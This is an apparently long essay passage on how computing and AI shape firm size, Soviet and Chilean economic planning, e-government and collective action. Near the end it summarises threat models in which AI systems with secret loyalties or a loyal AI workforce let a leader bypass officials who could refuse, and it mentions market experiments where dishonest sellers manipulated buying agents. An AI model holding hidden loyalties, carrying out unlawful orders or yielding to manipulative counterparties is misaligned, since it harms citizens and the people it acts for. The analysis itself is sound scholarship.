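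In a 2019 draft, Lashkari and colleagues examined records of French firms' investment in software and hardware from 1995 to 2007. Within each industry, larger firms used more information technology per worker, from businesses with a few staff up to multinationals with tens of thousands. This held whether they measured size by sales, employees, number of plants or layers of organisation. Their interpretation, which is close to Coase's, is that firms become harder to organise as they grow and information technology offsets some of the difficulty, so large firms need more of it.

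When computing gets cheaper, large firms therefore save a larger share of their costs. For illustration, if computing makes up 10% of a large firm's costs and 4% of a small one's, halving its price cuts their total costs by about 5% and 2%. The large firm can then lower its prices and win customers. It also cannot easily replace computers with extra staff. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.39, meaning that a 10% change in the relative price of computing shifts the mix of inputs by only about 4%.

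When the fall in computing prices from 1990 to 2007 is put into a model of the French economy, the model produces about half of the actual rise in the market share of the largest 1% and 5% of firms. This result depends on the model being right, since nobody can observe how French firms would have developed without cheaper computers. But the underlying pattern in the firms' records is broad and consistent.

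American data suggest that investment in information technology helped the large firms grow. Using confidential census records of about 5,000 firms between 2004 and 2013, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang reported in 2023 that each extra $60 a firm invested in the technology per worker came with about $1 million more in revenue and two more employees. The average firm in the sample had about 3,800 workers, so the extra investment would cost it around $230,000.

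In a 2025 revision of *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023), the effect on revenue remains but the effect on employment becomes doubtful. The employment effect disappears when the researchers compare changes over several years, and also when they predict each firm's investment from the share of workers in its industry who sit at a desk. That share should affect computer use without depending on the firm's own success. The second method is open to question, though, because desk-based industries differ from others in many ways that could affect growth.

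"Scale without mass" is when a company works out a good way to do something in one place, puts it into software and copies it everywhere else. The pharmacy chain CVS did this across about 4,000 shops. Firms that invested more in this technology had more sites and entered more local markets and industries, and the gains in sales were largest for firms that were already large.

The effect on whole industries looks small. A 1% rise in computing investment per worker was associated with a 0.01% rise in the sales share of an industry's four largest firms. Even doubling that investment would raise the share by less than 1%, too little to explain much of the growth in concentration. Computing has a far larger effect in the French model, and the two estimates are difficult to reconcile because one compares industries and the other simulates an economy.

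### Factories that sold more to outsiders

These results concern how much firms sell, but the 1987 forecast was mainly about how many stages of production they keep in-house. *Production Chain Organization in the Digital Age* (Forman and McElheran, 2025) tests the forecast directly with census records for more than 5,600 American manufacturing plants. The census asked each plant how much of its output went to other plants in the same firm for further work, so the researchers could measure what crossed the firm's boundary without relying on ownership.

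An early draft, *Firm Organization in the Digital Age* (Forman and McElheran, 2018), compared the same plants in 1992, before businesses could use the internet commercially, and in 2002. The share of output that stayed in the firm for further processing fell from 14% to 12%. It fell more in plants that had begun using the internet to coordinate with outside partners. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with a share about 8% lower, or roughly one percentage point. Technology for coordinating inside the firm made no difference to the share.

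Some plants might have adopted the internet because they already planned to sell more to outsiders. The researchers therefore predicted adoption from factors the plants didn't control, such as the local cost of providing telephone lines, and reached much the same conclusion. The draft's figures may differ from the final ones, but the published paper also finds a significant decline and evidence that the internet caused it.

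Even in 1992, only about a seventh of output stayed inside the firm, and many plants whose firms owned businesses at the next stage of production sent them nothing. Most of the plants' trade was already with outsiders, though Hagel had pictured integrated firms breaking up. According to a Cornell University summary (Mangus-Sharpe 2024, *Research*), the plants that adapted most had already been selling both inside and outside their firms. They could shift sales from one to the other without having to find their first customer.

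### Why the findings fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from studies measuring different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Evidence | What "size" meant | What happened with more IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* | US industries, 1976–1989 | Employees and sales per firm, and two other measures | Average firm became smaller |
| Lashkari and colleagues | French firms, 1995–2007, and a model | Share of sales held by the largest firms | Largest firms gained share |
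| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | About 5,000 US firms, 2004–2013 | Sales, market share and employees | Sales and share rose, employees hardly changed |
| Forman and McElheran | Over 5,600 US plants, 1992 and 2002 | Share of output kept for the firm's next stage | Share fell if plants used the internet with partners |

All the later results can hold for a single company at once. A furniture maker with three factories might saw its own timber, build the furniture and sell it in one region. Better software lets it run ten factories in the same way, so its sales triple. Online ordering lets it buy sawn timber from a specialist and close its sawmill. With new machines, each factory needs fewer people. The company is now much larger by sales, less vertically integrated, and perhaps no larger by headcount.

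Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that technology mostly lowered the cost of dealing with outsiders in the 1980s and 1990s, and that company-wide software and cloud computing later lowered internal costs by more. This fits Coase's account of the firm's boundary, but the explanation was fitted to results already known. Forman and McElheran provide stronger support because they compared two kinds of technology use in the same plants over the same years, and found that only outward-facing technology moved the boundary.

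### AI agents and the boundary of the firm

AI agents could lower the cost of using markets by more than any exchange did. In 1986, Malone and colleagues imagined similar "automated buyers' agents" that would compare flights by a traveller's own rules for trading price against convenience. An agent can now also read a supplier's catalogue in any format, ask questions and bargain. That removes one of Covisint's difficulties, which was that everybody first had to put products and orders into a common format.

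Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, set out this possibility. They expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, and to make workable some kinds of market that are too laborious for people, for example because each participant would have to state detailed preferences. In the earlier example, m would fall towards zero and the firm would keep hardly any tasks.

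*The Headless Firm* makes a similar argument about how costs grow. If 50 businesses each build a special connection to every other, they need 1,225 connections. If they all use one shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging requests, they need 50. According to the paper, this should favour small specialised suppliers, with a layer on top that assembles their work for each customer. Somebody must still check the work, and in the paper's model the cost of checking grows with the amount of work done. A company that buys from 50 tiny suppliers may therefore spend as much on inspection as it saves on connections.

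The case for larger firms is that AI could ease the limits on management. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), consider whether agents could remove some of the constraints that have kept firms from growing. Coase's managers made more mistakes as they took on more tasks, but a company that can copy a capable agent as often as it likes may not face the same rise in costs. If AI cut m from £100 to £40 and k from £5 to £1, the firm in the example would keep 40 tasks instead of 20, even though using the market had become 60% cheaper. "Scale without mass" also supports this case, since an agent that does a job well in one branch can be copied to a thousand.

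Agents also blur Coase's distinction between firms and markets. In a firm, as he saw it, somebody could direct the work as needs arose, without a new contract each time. A business that rents an AI agent can give it a new instruction every hour while employing nobody, and the company that runs the model is legally an outside supplier. Such a business might have a tiny headcount, but by Coase's definition it would have brought a great deal of work inside, because the agent follows its orders. Forecasts that AI will produce one-person companies worth billions could therefore come true without markets taking over any coordination from management.

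### Experiments in which agents trade

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, to see how well agents buy and sell. In one set-up, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 acted for businesses such as restaurants. With an ideal search tool, the leading models of 2025 got customers close to the best possible outcome. Their results got much worse as the market grew, and every model tended to accept the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Dishonest sellers also manipulated some models.

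If that bias persisted, easier search would bring buyers little benefit, because their agents would not compare offers. Sellers would compete to answer fastest, which would probably favour companies with the most computing power. Newer models may well choose more carefully, and a buyer can instruct an agent to wait for several offers, so this weakness is easier to correct than the suppliers' distrust of Covisint.

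In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, each of whom had a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, or about $22 each. In parallel runs of the market, people whose agent used a stronger model got better terms, and those with the weaker model did not seem to notice. A company that can afford better agents than its suppliers could gain the same advantage in every negotiation.

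The participants in Project Deal were colleagues, so they could find each other the next morning if a bicycle turned out to be broken, and nobody wanted a reputation at work for cheating. Working for the same employer gave them the trust that strangers would have needed to establish, so the experiment mostly tested the searching and haggling that agents are best at.

Consumer products have begun to do the same job outside the laboratory. OpenAI's dots can make purchases through accounts that the user connects. Their use will show whether people trust software with their money, but it will reveal less about the size of firms, for the same reason that applied to online shopping.

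### The costs that remain

Making search easier can also make it less effective. Suppose 1,000 buyers each ask three of 300 suppliers for a quote, so each supplier gets ten requests on average. If agents let every buyer ask all 300, each supplier gets 1,000 requests for the same number of orders. Suppliers would need their own agents to answer them and would have less reason to take any single request seriously. Shahidi and colleagues list this congestion among the new frictions that agents may bring, along with price obfuscation, in which sellers make their true prices hard to compare. The telegraph in Yates's account caused a milder version of the problem, because it widened the market and gave buyers more suppliers to consult.

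Liability is less settled. If a buyer's agent orders 10,000 parts of the wrong size, the loss might fall on the buyer, the supplier or the agent's developer, depending on the contract and the court. Inside one company, the owners bear the loss whichever department made the mistake. Until contracts and courts make liability for outside deals predictable, companies are likely to limit what their agents may sign and require a person to approve larger orders.

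The car company's brake hose involves the costs that are hardest to remove. Suppose the supplier must spend £1 million on a mould that fits only this car and would fetch £100,000 from anyone else. Once the mould exists, the carmaker can demand a lower price, and the supplier may do better to accept a large cut than to sell the mould. A supplier that foresees this will refuse to build the mould without protection. The carmaker can sign a long contract, pay for the mould itself or make the hose in its own factory. An AI agent that negotiates in seconds does not make the mould useful to anyone else, and it makes it easier for the carmaker to reopen the price every week.

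AI could help write the long contract. It might foresee hundreds of situations a lawyer would miss and propose a term for each. But a term protects the supplier only if an outsider can later establish what happened, and "respond promptly and fairly if the hose cracks in cold weather" leaves much open to dispute. Sensors and shared records would settle some of those disputes. For the rest, the carmaker has to rely on a supplier it has known for years, or on its own staff, whom it can tell to fix the hose.

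## Computers in national planning and government offices

Coase wondered why one giant firm does not produce everything. The Soviet Union came close to trying that arrangement. The state owned the factories, and planners in Moscow decided what most of them made and who received it.

Planners first collected reports from each factory on what it had made, what it could make and what materials it needed. They compared the reports and wrote a plan in which, ideally, every factory's needs matched another factory's output. The ministries, each of which ran an industry, then passed orders down to the factories. This was slow with paper and mechanical calculators, and it became harder as the economy produced more kinds of goods. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov estimated in 1962 that without new methods the planning bureaucracy would grow almost fortyfold by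 1980.

### A computer network for the Soviet economy

Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, proposed a remedy before Glushkov did. According to the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016), he had the idea of a national computer network in 1959 and wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The historian Slava Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that Kitov's computer centres would have served the armed forces in wartime and used their spare capacity in peacetime to work on economic problems. The military did not want to share them. Kitov had also criticised the Defence Ministry's record on computers, and he lost both his post and his party membership.

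Glushkov ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, and Soviet officials had recently gone from denouncing it to celebrating it. In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, asked Glushkov to prepare a computerised system for managing the economy. Glushkov visited about a hundred factories, mines and farms the following year. He also had permission to sit in the office of the head of Gosplan, the state planning agency, and watch him make decisions.

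The system Glushkov designed, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, was to have a computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 more in major cities and up to 20,000 local terminals in important workplaces. They would communicate over the existing telephone network, and any terminal could contact any other. Mathematical models would use the incoming data to plan production. Glushkov also wanted to include electronic payments, but the president of the Academy of Sciences persuaded him to leave them out as too controversial.

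Most of what follows about the project's fate comes from memories that Glushkov dictated to his daughter in January 1982, in the last weeks of his life. Malinovsky reprints them in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*. They are vivid and bitter, and Glushkov blames almost everyone but himself. He recalls telling Kosygin that OGAS would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He also forecast that it would bring in at least 100 billion roubles, though no country had built a similar system on which to base an estimate.

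### Eight years of committees

The first serious opponent of OGAS was Vadim Starovsky, head of the Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic data. The system would have given other agencies direct access to this data. Starovsky objected that Lenin had founded his agency and that it already told the government what it needed to know. In 1964 the government gave him the project to rework. His staff spent two years counting the documents that passed through two remote regional offices, and a commission then rejected their plan because it covered statistics but not planning.

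Gosplan took over in 1966. Two years later, by Glushkov's account, it had produced only a decree requiring each ministry to build its own system, on the understanding that the systems would somehow be connected later.

News that the United States was building the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, revived the plan. It reached the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, on 1 October 1970. Glushkov wanted a powerful new state committee to run OGAS. According to New East Digital Archive, the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Kosygin, by then prime minister, had promised their backing, but both were away that day. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, told the meeting about a poultry farm where a computer played music whenever a hen laid an egg. He suggested automating the other poultry farms before thinking about the whole economy.

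The Politburo compromised by approving a network of computer centres but dropping the economic models, and the new committee shrank to a department of an existing one. Glushkov heard two years later that Garbuzov had privately warned Kosygin that the party would use the committee to check up on his decisions. This is hearsay from a man with a grievance, but it agrees with the conclusion of Benjamin Peters, who wrote a book on the Soviet networks. In an interview with the anthropologist Ilana Gershon, Peters blames competition between ministries and agencies that were free to protect themselves. He contrasts this with the ARPANET, which had state funding and researchers who worked together, and credits the first networks to "cooperative capitalists, not competitive socialists".

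### How the three steps broke down

The 1971 party congress adopted OGAS as a goal, but the Soviet Union ended up with thousands of separate systems. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote from Soviet publications, describes how they fared.

Factory reports were unreliable, partly because planners usually based a factory's next target on its last result. Suppose a plant can make 120 refrigerators a week but makes 100, and planners add 3% each year. Its next target is 103, which is easy to meet. If the manager shows what the plant can really do, the next target is about 124, and he will miss it. Managers therefore had good reason to hide capacity. They also asked for more materials than they needed, in case the ministry cut the request or the supplier failed to deliver. A computer with accurate figures for every machine and part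 would have exposed both habits and made it harder to pass off a false figure as a "calculating error", an excuse that sometimes worked with paper records.

Someone then had to combine the reports, which the ministries had made almost impossible. Gerovitch (2015), in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, compares the ministries to fiefdoms. Each built a system that was incompatible with the others, so no one could compare a steel plant's output with a car plant's needs without copying the figures again. The timetable made matters worse. Factories had to request their metal 125 days before the year began, but most learned what they had to make only about a month before it, so even the most careful calculation started from a guess.

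Gerovitch reports that the number of documents in circulation rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion in the mid-1980s. The later figure is roughly eight a day for every person in the country, so it probably includes very small records, and some of the growth may come from a change in what counted as a document. Still, an increase is what one would expect if computers made it easy to demand reports.

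Finally, the orders had to change what factories did. A television factory in Lvov had one of the best computer systems in the country and could schedule supplies to the minute, but planners allocated those supplies three to four months at a time, so the factory lost almost as much working time as before. A radio factory in Barnaul sent its ministry accurate computer calculations of the materials it needed, but the ministry kept cutting its requests. Some ministries insisted on plans that the computer had shown to be impossible. A manager needed more than 60 signatures to make an ordinary flat iron.

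### Weak machines or reluctant managers

The simplest explanation for all this is that Soviet computers were too scarce and unreliable. In 1970 the country had about 5,500 of them, compared with 62,500 in the United States, and OGAS needed thousands of well-equipped local centres. When officials first studied the network, from 1964 to 1966, they could not get the hardware. Twenty years later the most common mainframes still broke down about once a week.

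The other explanation is that people who held information had reasons to keep it to themselves. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a case in which they had no such reasons. Around 1960, before OGAS, Glushkov's institute ran a telegraph line from a steelworks to a computer in Kiev, which advised the operator when to stop blowing air through the molten metal. Glushkov recalls in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* that output rose by at least 10%, and that the factory directors at once asked for more. The computer was far weaker than anything available in 1980, but it helped the directors meet their targets without giving the ministry any information.

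The same difference appears in the national figures. Between 1981 and 1985 Soviet industry installed an average of 520 systems a year to control production processes and only 180 to manage enterprises. By 1987 fewer than one factory in ten had a management system. Controlling a furnace is also technically easier than running a factory's accounts, stocks and schedules together, which must explain part of the gap.

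Lack of money or network technology does not explain the failure. The Soviet Union expected to spend 24.5 billion roubles on computing in the economy between 1966 and 1985, more than Glushkov had asked for, and its armed forces had working networks throughout. The contractor found that by the mid-1980s Soviet users no longer named hardware and software as their main complaint, and concluded that poor equipment mattered but the economic system mattered more. Existing computers ran at less than half their capacity even though everyone said there was a shortage.

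Weak computers would probably have delayed OGAS by a decade or more even if every ministry had supported it, but they do not explain why the project was not revived when computers improved. Honest reports would not have guaranteed success, because they would still have left out much of what Hayek called local knowledge.

### Chile's telex network

Chile tried computerised planning on a much smaller scale. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in 1970 and brought many of the country's factories under state control. In 1971 his government hired Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) and a later book by the same historian cover the project that followed, Cybersyn.

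Factories were to send figures on production, supplies and absence to Santiago every day by telex, a network of typewriters that print each other's messages. A program called Cyberstride would compare each figure with a forecast based on past figures and flag anything unusual. The factory would get the first chance to fix a problem, and the level above would be told only if the factory couldn't fix it. The designers also planned a simulator of the economy and a control room where officials could discuss the results. Chile had little access to foreign equipment, and according to an essay quoted by Afflictor, the team connected several hundred telex machines to a single outdated computer.

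The network's biggest test came in October 1972, when truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike. Medina says in WNYC Studios' *Cybernetics for the People* that about 50,000 vehicles blocked the streets of Santiago and the government had some 200 loyal trucks. Officials used the telex to find out which roads were open and decide what each truck should carry, and the government survived the strike.

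During the strike, officials used only Cybersyn's telex messaging, not Cyberstride or the control room, according to *Project Cybersyn*, a set of critical notes on Medina's research. By the same account, the telex's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record. Enthusiasts have still treated the episode as proof that Cybersyn worked.

It is also unclear how much the telex helped production. *Networked Information and Industrial Output* compares monthly figures for twenty industrial sectors with a model of how much each should have suffered from the loss of transport. The strike cut total output by about 9%. Four sectors that the government had given priority did better than the model predicted, by an average of 17 points on an index of output. But if four sectors were picked at random, there would be a one in ten chance of a gap over the rest at least as large. The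 sectors that did well also tended to be state-owned, with simple supply chains and soldiers to distribute their goods, any of which might have protected them.

The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, before the system was finished. Nobody knows whether Cyberstride would have spotted problems early enough to matter, or whether factory managers would have kept sending honest figures once officials in Santiago began using them to decide budgets and promotions. During the strike, the people at both ends of the line had wanted the same thing, and one old computer and some typewriters had been enough to coordinate them.

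### Who gained when cities bought computers

American city governments had no national plan to fulfil, and many had working computers. Their experience can show how computing affects power in an office when the equipment is not the obstacle.

*The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (Kraemer and Dutton, 1979) compared several forecasts of who would benefit from computing. Some researchers expected professional managers to gain, because computers would help them monitor subordinates. Others expected power to shift to technicians, to elected politicians, or to no particular group. Kraemer and Dutton added the possibility that computing would strengthen whoever was already in charge.

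The study used data collected in 1976 in 42 cities with more than 50,000 people, chosen to cover many ways of organising computing. Managers, mayors, council members and planners filled in questionnaires, and six researchers visited the cities to interview officials and read records. The researchers, normally two to a city, then judged whether the use of computer data had raised or lowered the influence of each kind of official.

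Computing had changed somebody's influence in about 80% of the cities. Planners and top managers each gained influence in about 27% of cities, mayors in 19% and department heads in 18%. City councils did worst, gaining in 5% and losing in 20%.

Who gained influence from computers depended on the form of government. Influence tended to move towards the mayor in cities with a strong elected mayor, towards the manager in cities run by a council-appointed manager, and towards the departments and planners in large cities, where departments had more independence. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that those who control an organisation also control how it uses computers, and use them to get more of what they already want. They noted that Erik Hoffman had reached a similar conclusion in 1977 about the Soviet Union.

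The evidence is limited because the influence scores are the researchers' judgements, made at one moment about a change over time, and the shifts were mostly small. Any one kind of official routinely used the databases on population and the local economy in only about a tenth of the cities. Kraemer and Dutton also left out the balance of power between city hall and the public. Still, James Danziger, Rob Kling and other colleagues developed the finding further in the 1982 book *Computers and Politics*, and it is consistent with the later survey of 155 cities in which the number of middle managers fell or rose depending on who made the decisions.

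### The promise of e-government

By 2000 most American governments had websites, and reformers expected online services to bring the administrative reform that office computers had not. In *Information Technology and Administrative Reform*, Kraemer and King (2003) argued that this forecast repeated an old mistake by assuming that the people who run government offices want to change them.

In the 1970s, for example, a group of projects tried to join up social services. A poor family in an American city might deal with a dozen public and private agencies. The federal health and welfare department and many local governments paid for shared computer systems to record clients, needs and results, hoping that shared records would lead the agencies to merge their work. The agencies saw no benefit to themselves, and the systems disappeared along with the reform.

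Accounting systems did much better. They often forced finance directors and department heads to reveal practices they had long kept to themselves. But city leaders had wanted central control of budgets since the early twentieth century, so the software helped with a reform that already had powerful supporters.

Kraemer and King think managers understand well what the technology can do for their own interests, although promoters of e-government often argue that managers don't understand it. They also doubt that government needed a revolution, since bureaucracies do complicated work fairly reliably. They accept that much of their evidence dates from before the web, and complain that researchers had almost stopped collecting more.

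Their argument is hard to test, even with better data, because if a government changes after buying computers, one can always say that its leaders must have wanted the change. A fair test has to identify beforehand who holds power and what they want, as the city study partly did by considering each city's form of government.

### Where digital government changed something

Estonia is the usual counter-example. After regaining independence in 1991, it had to rebuild its administration and had few old computer systems to protect. Since 2001 its agencies have exchanged data through X-Road, a shared set of rules and software for secure requests between databases. Each agency keeps its own records, and the law forbids setting up a separate database to collect the same data. Tax returns arrive already filled in with figures from employers and banks, and nearly all taxpayers file online.

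This design avoided the fight that OGAS lost, because no ministry had to hand its data to a rival. It clearly changed services, but the evidence on staffing is much weaker. Estonia's well-known estimates of the working time that X-Road saves are calculated from the number of requests, assuming that one in twenty replaces a contact between people and saves fifteen minutes. They do not show that any office employs fewer people.

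India provides stronger evidence. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) studied a reform of the programme that pays rural households for public work. Under the old system in the state of Bihar, several levels of officials passed money down to villages in advance and accounted for it later. In a large randomised experiment, some villages instead got money only after entering the details of the workers to be paid in an online system. Spending fell by 24% with no fall in the work provided, and the personal wealth of programme officials fell by about 10%, but payments to workers took longer. When the national government extended the reform, spending fell by 19%.

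The officials who lost out were those who had held the information, the same kind of officials who had defeated OGAS. They could not stop this reform because higher levels of government wanted it and controlled the money. This fits Kraemer and Dutton's finding about power, but it also shows that strengthening those at the top can sometimes greatly improve a service.

### AI and the federal cuts of 2025

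In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in practice, to cut federal spending and staff. Some people involved expected AI to take over much of the work. *Wired* reported in May that a recruiter who had worked with DOGE was hiring engineers to build AI agents, and claimed that these could free the equivalent of at least 70,000 full-time staff within a year. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress the same month that AI would help the tax service keep up collections with fewer people.

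The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 271,000 fewer federal employees in November 2025 than in January. But the government did not choose who would leave by working out which jobs a machine could do. Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office, estimated in August that about 80% of those leaving that year would go voluntarily, many of them by accepting an offer of several months' pay without work. The tax service lost about a quarter of its staff in the first months of the year, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, its internal watchdog. The agency had no AI system in place that could have done their jobs.

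In September 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that the personnel office had acted unlawfully when it directed other agencies to fire probationary staff. That month the agency that manages federal buildings asked hundreds of employees it had laid off to come back, the Associated Press reported.

The best-documented use of AI in the cuts was at the Department of Veterans Affairs. A DOGE engineer wrote a program that used a language model to identify contracts the department could do without. *ProPublica* obtained the code and found that the program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, and marked over 2,000 as dispensable. The department said that staff reviewed the results. It is not publicly known how many contracts were cancelled because of them.

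Much of this was bad engineering. The model was already out of date, and a current one given the whole contract would make far fewer mistakes about its price. It would still lack information about whether hospital staff could do the job themselves, because that isn't in the contract. The episode also fits the city studies, since the people in control had already decided to cut and used the software to find places to do it.

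Federal agencies were also adopting AI in more ordinary ways. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that eleven agencies had reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024. These figures count projects, not how much work they did, and they predate the cuts.

### The agentic state

Advocates of AI in government want to go much further than chatbots. *The Agentic State* (2025), a white paper by Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former chief information officer, and several colleagues, proposes that AI agents handle much of public administration, including benefits, permits, procurement and inspection. Officials would set goals and limits and supervise the results. Someone who loses their job, for example, might not need to fill in any forms, because an agent could check the records, work out what help the law allows and arrange it.

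Such agents would remove several of the obstacles that Glushkov faced. Ministries would no longer need a common format, and agents could compare what a factory or an agency reports with invoices, meter readings or satellite images, which would make misreporting easier to detect. But somebody still has to give the agents access to those records, and an agency that would lose money or influence as a result can refuse. The Indian reform worked because officials had to supply the data to get the funds.

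Removing officials from individual decisions has also sometimes gone badly. From 2015 an Australian scheme called Robodebt used software to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had rightly claimed benefits. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the scheme.

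This was a simple rule, and a good AI model would detect the error at once. The greater problem was that the government did not act on the objections it received. A royal commission reported in 2023 that department lawyers had warned at the start that the method needed a change in the law, and that officials had not told the cabinet about this.

### Officials who can refuse

The Australian lawyers failed, but having to work through other people can limit what a ruler does. A head of government who wants to jail opponents or ignore an election needs police to make arrests, clerks to process the papers and soldiers to stay loyal. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Members of the elite unit chosen for the attack refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

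*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this limit, because a leader with AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would no longer need to persuade many people. It describes three dangers. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal to them personally. Developers could give systems secret loyalties that users cannot detect. A small group could also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

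Replacing officials with copies of one AI model can make an unlawful order more likely to be carried out. Suppose the order needs 300 officials, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the order needs only ten officials, the chance is about 90%. If 300 copies of one AI model do the work and all respond in the same way, they are in effect one official, and the chance that the order goes through is 99%.

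Real officials are not independent either. They watch each other, and many obey because everyone else does, so 5% is too optimistic an estimate for people. But if developers train the model to refuse unlawful orders almost always, all 300 copies will refuse, and nobody can pressure them by threatening their careers or families. Davidson and colleagues recommend this kind of training, along with outside checks for hidden loyalties in models and rules that prevent any one person from controlling a government's AI systems. The protection depends on who writes the model's rules and whether others can inspect them.

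Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect a similar loss of power without any plot. In their view, governments have served citizens partly because they depended on those citizens for taxes, soldiers and staff. If AI did the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government could neglect its people and still function. Each step might look sensible, such as replacing a slow office with a faster system, but voters might find the process harder to reverse as it went on.

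Oil states are the nearest comparison. Governments funded by oil need less from their citizens, and political scientists have found that they tend to be less democratic. Norway is rich in oil but remains a democracy, probably because it had strong elections, courts and parties before it found any. That suggests institutions can outlast the government's economic dependence on citizens that helped to create them, at least for some decades. However, Norway's government still needs human judges, police and civil servants, so its example doesn't test what Kulveit and colleagues fear most.

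The power to refuse also has drawbacks, because officials can use it against good orders as well as bad ones. Starovsky and Garbuzov used it against a plan that Soviet leaders had asked for, and village officials in Bihar would have used it, if they could, to keep taking money meant for poor labourers. An elected government could reasonably want staff who carry out its lawful decisions without years of obstruction, and AI agents could provide that. The difficulty is ensuring that unlawful orders can still be refused when no clerk has to stamp them.

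## Collective action without a formal organisation

A government can order its officials to cooperate, but citizens who want a cleaner river or a different government have nobody who can order the others to help. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to act on a shared interest because their members are tempted to leave the effort to others, like the neighbour who skips the street clean-up.

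Suppose 10,000 households live along a river, and cleaning it would cost each household £50 and bring it £100 of benefit. One household's £50 pays for only a ten-thousandth of the work, which brings that household a penny's worth of cleaner river. If it cares only about its own budget, it keeps the £50 and hopes the others pay. By Olson's reasoning, this happens even if all 10,000 agree on the goal and on how to reach it.

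A large group can overcome free-riding if somebody either compels members to pay, as a tax office does, or offers contributors a benefit that nobody else gets. Small groups have a better chance because one member may gain enough to act alone. If cleaning a pond costs £250 and one of five neighbours runs a campsite that would earn £600 more as a result, the campsite owner will probably pay, and the other four will benefit for free.

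People also give to charity and sign petitions, so narrow self-interest cannot be the whole story. A common way to allow for this is to say that someone joins in when

p × b + s > c

Here b is what the shared goal is worth to her, and p is how much her contribution raises the chance of reaching it. The reward for taking part, s, may be pleasure, reputation or pay, and c is what she gives up by taking part. In a large group p is close to zero, so whether she takes part depends almost entirely on whether s is greater than c. Unions raise s by giving members benefits such as insurance. The internet mostly lowered c, but by very different amounts for different steps of collective action.

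| Step | What it takes | What the internet did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Learning who shares the aim and reaching them | Made it very cheap |
| Pooling contributions | Collecting money, text or code and fitting it together | Made it cheap for anything that travels as data and splits into small pieces |
| Deciding | Choosing one course that the losing side will accept | Made voting cheap, but did not settle who may vote or why the losers should comply |
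| Holding together | Keeping people in when taking part becomes costly | Helped people warn each other, but gave the police records of who took part |
| Enforcing agreements | Making members and outsiders keep their promises | Did little until blockchains arrived |

### What volunteers built

In 1991 a Finnish student, Linus Torvalds, released the core of an operating system, Linux, and let anyone improve it. Ten years later, thousands of programmers were contributing to it without a boss or, in many cases, a wage. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, the law professor Yochai Benkler (2002) called this "peer production". He thought it was a new way of organising work, distinct from firms and markets, in which people choose their own tasks. People usually know their own skills and interests better than a manager does, so they may choose better, provided that others filter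 out the work of those who overrate themselves.

Benkler's answer to Olson was that people need little reward to contribute if each contribution is small. Tens of thousands of people helped to map the craters of Mars in five-minute sessions, doing work that would normally take full-time scientists. This works only if the parts of a job do not depend on one another, most of them are small, and somebody can check and combine them with little effort. The approach works badly for novels because their chapters depend on each other, and Brooks found the same problem with the programming work on OS/360.

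Peer production also needs protection from anyone who would take the result and sell it. Much free software, including Linux, carries a licence that stops people from combining it with their own code and releasing the result on more restrictive terms. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, gave up any plan to make money from the site after Spanish contributors threatened to start a rival version.

Benkler did not expect peer production to replace firms or markets, and its best examples have lasted. Linux is part of every Android phone and has run all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers since 2017. Wikipedia has more than 60 million articles in some 300 languages. But Linux did not remain a volunteer project. By the Linux Foundation's counts in the 2010s, companies paid for more than 80% of the work on its kernel. Firms such as Intel and Red Hat sold products that depended on Linux, so contributing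 was worthwhile for them even if others did not. Linus Torvalds still decides which changes go into the kernel.

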